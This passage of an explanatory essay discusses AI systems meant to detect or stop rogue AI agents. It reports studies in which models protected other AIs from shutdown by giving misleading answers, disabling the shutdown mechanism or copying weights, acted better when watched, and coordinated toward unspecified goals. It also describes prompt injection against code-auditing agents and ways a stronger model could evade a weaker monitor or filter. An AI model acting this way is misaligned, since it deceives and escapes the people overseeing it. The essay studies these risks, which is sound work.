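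*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a defender's work. An agent at a fictional company had to grade another AI's work or manage the files that held the other AI's weights. If the agent followed its instructions, the other AI would be shut down. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other AI without being asked to, for example by giving misleading answers, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights to another server.

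*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism for shutting down another AI in 99.7% of trials when company records showed that the two had worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly, arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal. The models also protected AIs with a record of being uncooperative, though less often. This matters because a rogue agent would usually be a stranger or an opponent to the defender.

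The researchers don't claim that the models felt any loyalty. One of them explained in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that "peer-preservation" describes the outcome, not a motive. Critics suggested that the models may have recognised the scenario as a simulation. Kahn also mentions Google DeepMind research which found that models almost never schemed to avoid their own shutdown unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation study, said that her team's prompts contained no such language.

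A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same general pattern in five of the models, though the rates sometimes differed. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they retested that model. The replication then replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models it tested this way protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

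This makes a special loyalty among AIs less likely. The models may be reluctant to give a judgement that will have a harsh result, much as a teacher may hesitate to fail a student who would then be expelled. If so, it could help to have the defending AI report whether a program matches a known rogue agent without telling it what will happen to the program, though a capable model might guess.

### Turned by what it reads

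A defending AI has to read material from people who want it to fail. In 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a policy research institute, tested AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on a widely advertised defensive task, checking the security of code from an untrusted source. They showed that whoever supplied the code could use prompt injection to make the agent run harmful commands on the user's computer, despite the agent's existing safeguards.

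AI Now believes that developers can't fix this within the models, because the models cannot distinguish safe instructions from untrusted data. It advises organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a well-protected system. Giving up AI agents would also put defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers would keep theirs, and people alone could not have found the thousands of software flaws that Anthropic's scans detected in 2026.

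It may be more practical to limit what a hijacked agent can do. AI Now is most worried about agents that read untrusted material and can also run code or reach sensitive systems. A defender could separate these jobs by having one model read the suspicious code on an isolated machine, with no tools and only two possible answers, "suspicious" or "clear". A simple program would then act on the answer. An attacker who hijacked this model could get a false "clear", but could not make it run commands. AI Now also counts false answers as a danger if people rely on them for security decisions, so separating the jobs would reduce the harm but not remove it.

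A truthful AI that reads web pages has the same weakness, because a fraudulent page could contain text telling the AI to vouch for it. Defenders can also exploit this weakness in hostile agents. Palisade planted instructions in its decoys to detect language models among the intruders.

The more people use an AI filter, the more an attacker gains by fooling it, because a message that gets through can be sent to all of them. If each new version of a message has a 1% chance of fooling the filter, the chance that at least one of 300 versions works is about 95%. The attacker can test all 300 in private if the filter runs on an open-weight model. If it runs on its operator's servers, the operator could notice somebody testing hundreds of versions, but the filter would have to read users' messages on those servers.

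### Whose side the owner is on

A defending AI can also do harm when it works exactly as its owner wants. An AI that can find and delete a rogue agent on any computer could also find and delete a journalist's files. Karnofsky hopes for AI systems that are corrigible, meaning that they let people alter them or shut them down. This protects people from an AI that goes wrong, but not from the people who control it. He suggests that safe AI could help governments detect violations of an agreement on AI, and even have military uses in enforcing it, but he admits that such uses bring "many concerns of their own".

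There is fairly strong evidence that models follow their owners against other people's interests. Most of the customer-service models that Jiang and colleagues tested promoted the company's choice when told to, and Anthropic found that a company's standing instructions could get Mythos 5.1 to state things it knew to be false. A defending AI with either weakness would protect its users only while its owner wanted it to.

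The owner of a defending AI can be a problem without being malicious. An AI company that runs a detector may find that the rogue agents are its own. OpenAI seems to have found the agents on DseWiki in June 2026, but the public learned of them only in September, from outsiders. A detector that reported only to OpenAI would not have informed the public any sooner.

The best protection against an unreliable defending AI is to have more than one, with independent owners. People can choose among different truthful assistants and stop using one that seems biased, and several groups can search the same public websites for rogue agents and check each other's results. But few people would want dozens of organisations to have an AI that can break into computers to hunt rogue agents, so a handful of governments or companies would probably control any such AI. Courts and outside inspectors would have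 to restrain those owners, and would need access to the AI's instructions and a record of what it had done.

### Weaker than what it faces

People may trust an older or smaller model more because they have had longer to test it, but it may then have to judge a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models do this in four games:

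- In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
- In debate, a judge decides which of two AI debaters is right.
- In the code game, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another looks for it.
- In a simulated escape, one model tries to get out of a fictional AI company and another tries to stop it.

The researchers rated each model's general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a side rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win about one contest in 11. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if people could build a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each have an 85% chance of success would have only a 52% chance overall. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success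 rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the simulated escape.

The debate result is the most relevant to persuasion. A more capable judge did better, but more capable debaters were not better at misleading it, at least on the main set of questions. This suggests that a fairly weak truthful AI may judge well if it hears a strong argument from each side. That result depends on the debaters opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

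The code game's 10% result is also less discouraging than it looks. Stronger models won more often because more of their hidden functions worked, not because they hid them better. But the hidden functions were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. The simulated escape measured how well models could describe an escape to a narrator, not how well they could carry one out. The models in all four games are also much weaker than today's.

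A weak defender can make up for some of its weakness if it gets many chances to catch an attack. If a monitor detects only 10% of an agent's harmful actions, and an attack takes 20 of them, the monitor has an 88% chance of detecting at least one, provided the chances are independent. But a stronger opponent may identify which actions the monitor can't detect and use only those, and then the monitor is no more likely to catch an attack of 20 actions than an attack of one.

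A weaker judge can also wrongly reject a stronger system's correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that models underrated other models that were more accurate, because a judge that has the wrong answer to a question marks the right one as a mistake. A truthful AI that had fallen behind the systems it checks could therefore "correct" true statements, and its users could not easily tell.

### Tools with no goals of their own

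Developers can make a defending AI more trustworthy by making it less like an agent. Karnofsky suggests limited systems, such as ones that don't plan many steps ahead, or ones trained on whether people approve of their plans rather than on the results. These would be less useful than the most capable systems, but also less dangerous.

The narrowest tools avoid several problems. A program that compares files with a known copy of a rogue agent has no sympathy for the agent and doesn't obey text inside the files. Narrow tools needn't be less accurate. The small models that Jiang and colleagues trained to recognise exploitative sales talk did much better than general-purpose models. But narrow tools are weak against anything unfamiliar. An agent that rewrites its own files would get past the comparison, and recognising it would require a more general AI.

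The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wants to build a general AI that has no goals. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he described how agents in recent incidents worked together toward goals that nobody had specified. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, thinks current training encourages this. Models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then to give answers that users approve of, which can teach them to seek approval by flattery or deceit.

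LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, explains that Scientist AI's training depends only on a fixed set of data and its starting assumptions, and never on what happens after it gives an answer. Suppose an AI predicts that a bank will fail, and the prediction causes customers to withdraw their money until the bank fails. Training that rewarded the AI for being right would teach it that alarming predictions can lead to reward. Scientist AI could not learn this because its training would never include the result.

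The training also separates "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true". That might help against prompt injection, because the predictor should treat a line such as "this program is safe" as something somebody wrote, and infer why they wrote it. Nobody has shown this would work against a determined attacker.

LawZero wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and a separate program compares the estimates with safety limits before letting the agent continue.

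Someone has to set those limits, and small risks add up. If the guardrail allowed any action with less than a 1% chance of serious harm, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, each with a 0.5% chance, would cause serious harm five times a day on average. To reduce that to about once every three years, the average risk per action would have to be around one in a million. The predictor would need to estimate very small probabilities accurately, which is hard to test.

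In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. Serious harm would require the predictor to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and the training penalises the resulting inaccuracy. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero also proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

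If the design works, it should help most with the risk of the defending AI siding with other AIs, since the predictor would have no stake in whether another model survived. It would help less with shared mistakes, because the predictor would presumably learn from much of the same text as other models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero hopes to shift control from the few companies that build AI to the people who use and deploy it, though those people could set the limits badly too. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so there are no results yet to compare with those of existing models.

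### Testing from outside and asking a person

Outside testers can look for most of these faults before anyone relies on a defender, but they have to test it in the conditions where the faults appear. Vaid's agents behaved well alone but badly in teams, so testing a single agent would have missed the problem. Some of the models that protected other models from shutdown behaved better when they thought people were watching. Testers therefore need to test the defender both alone and with other agents, and both with and without signs that it is being observed. The results will still be doubtful for models that often recognise a test.

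Testers should also give two checkers the same cases, because separate scores don't show how often both fail together. If a pair never fails together on 300 randomly chosen cases, the testers can be about 95% confident that it fails together on less than 1% of such cases. This doesn't hold for cases an attacker has chosen.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that works even when nobody knows the right answers. The tester asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. The same method works for harder claims, as long as exactly one of each pair is true. It can't detect models that are consistently wrong, with both accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

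No test can rule out every fault, so a person should confirm any irreversible action. AI Now doubts that this is enough, because people tend to trust automated advice and grow tired of answering requests for approval. Fewer requests would give the person more time for each. Someone with 50 minutes to approve 500 actions has six seconds for each one. If only five of those actions are irreversible and the agent asks about those alone, the person has ten minutes for each.

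Giving a person ten minutes to review a hunter agent's decision helps only if the person can check something besides the agent's own account. Before the agent deletes a program from a hospital's server, for example, the person could look at the server's records and call the hospital to ask what the program does. The agent could disconnect the program in the meantime if the hospital had agreed in advance that this was safe. If disconnecting it might endanger patients, a person would need to confirm that step too.
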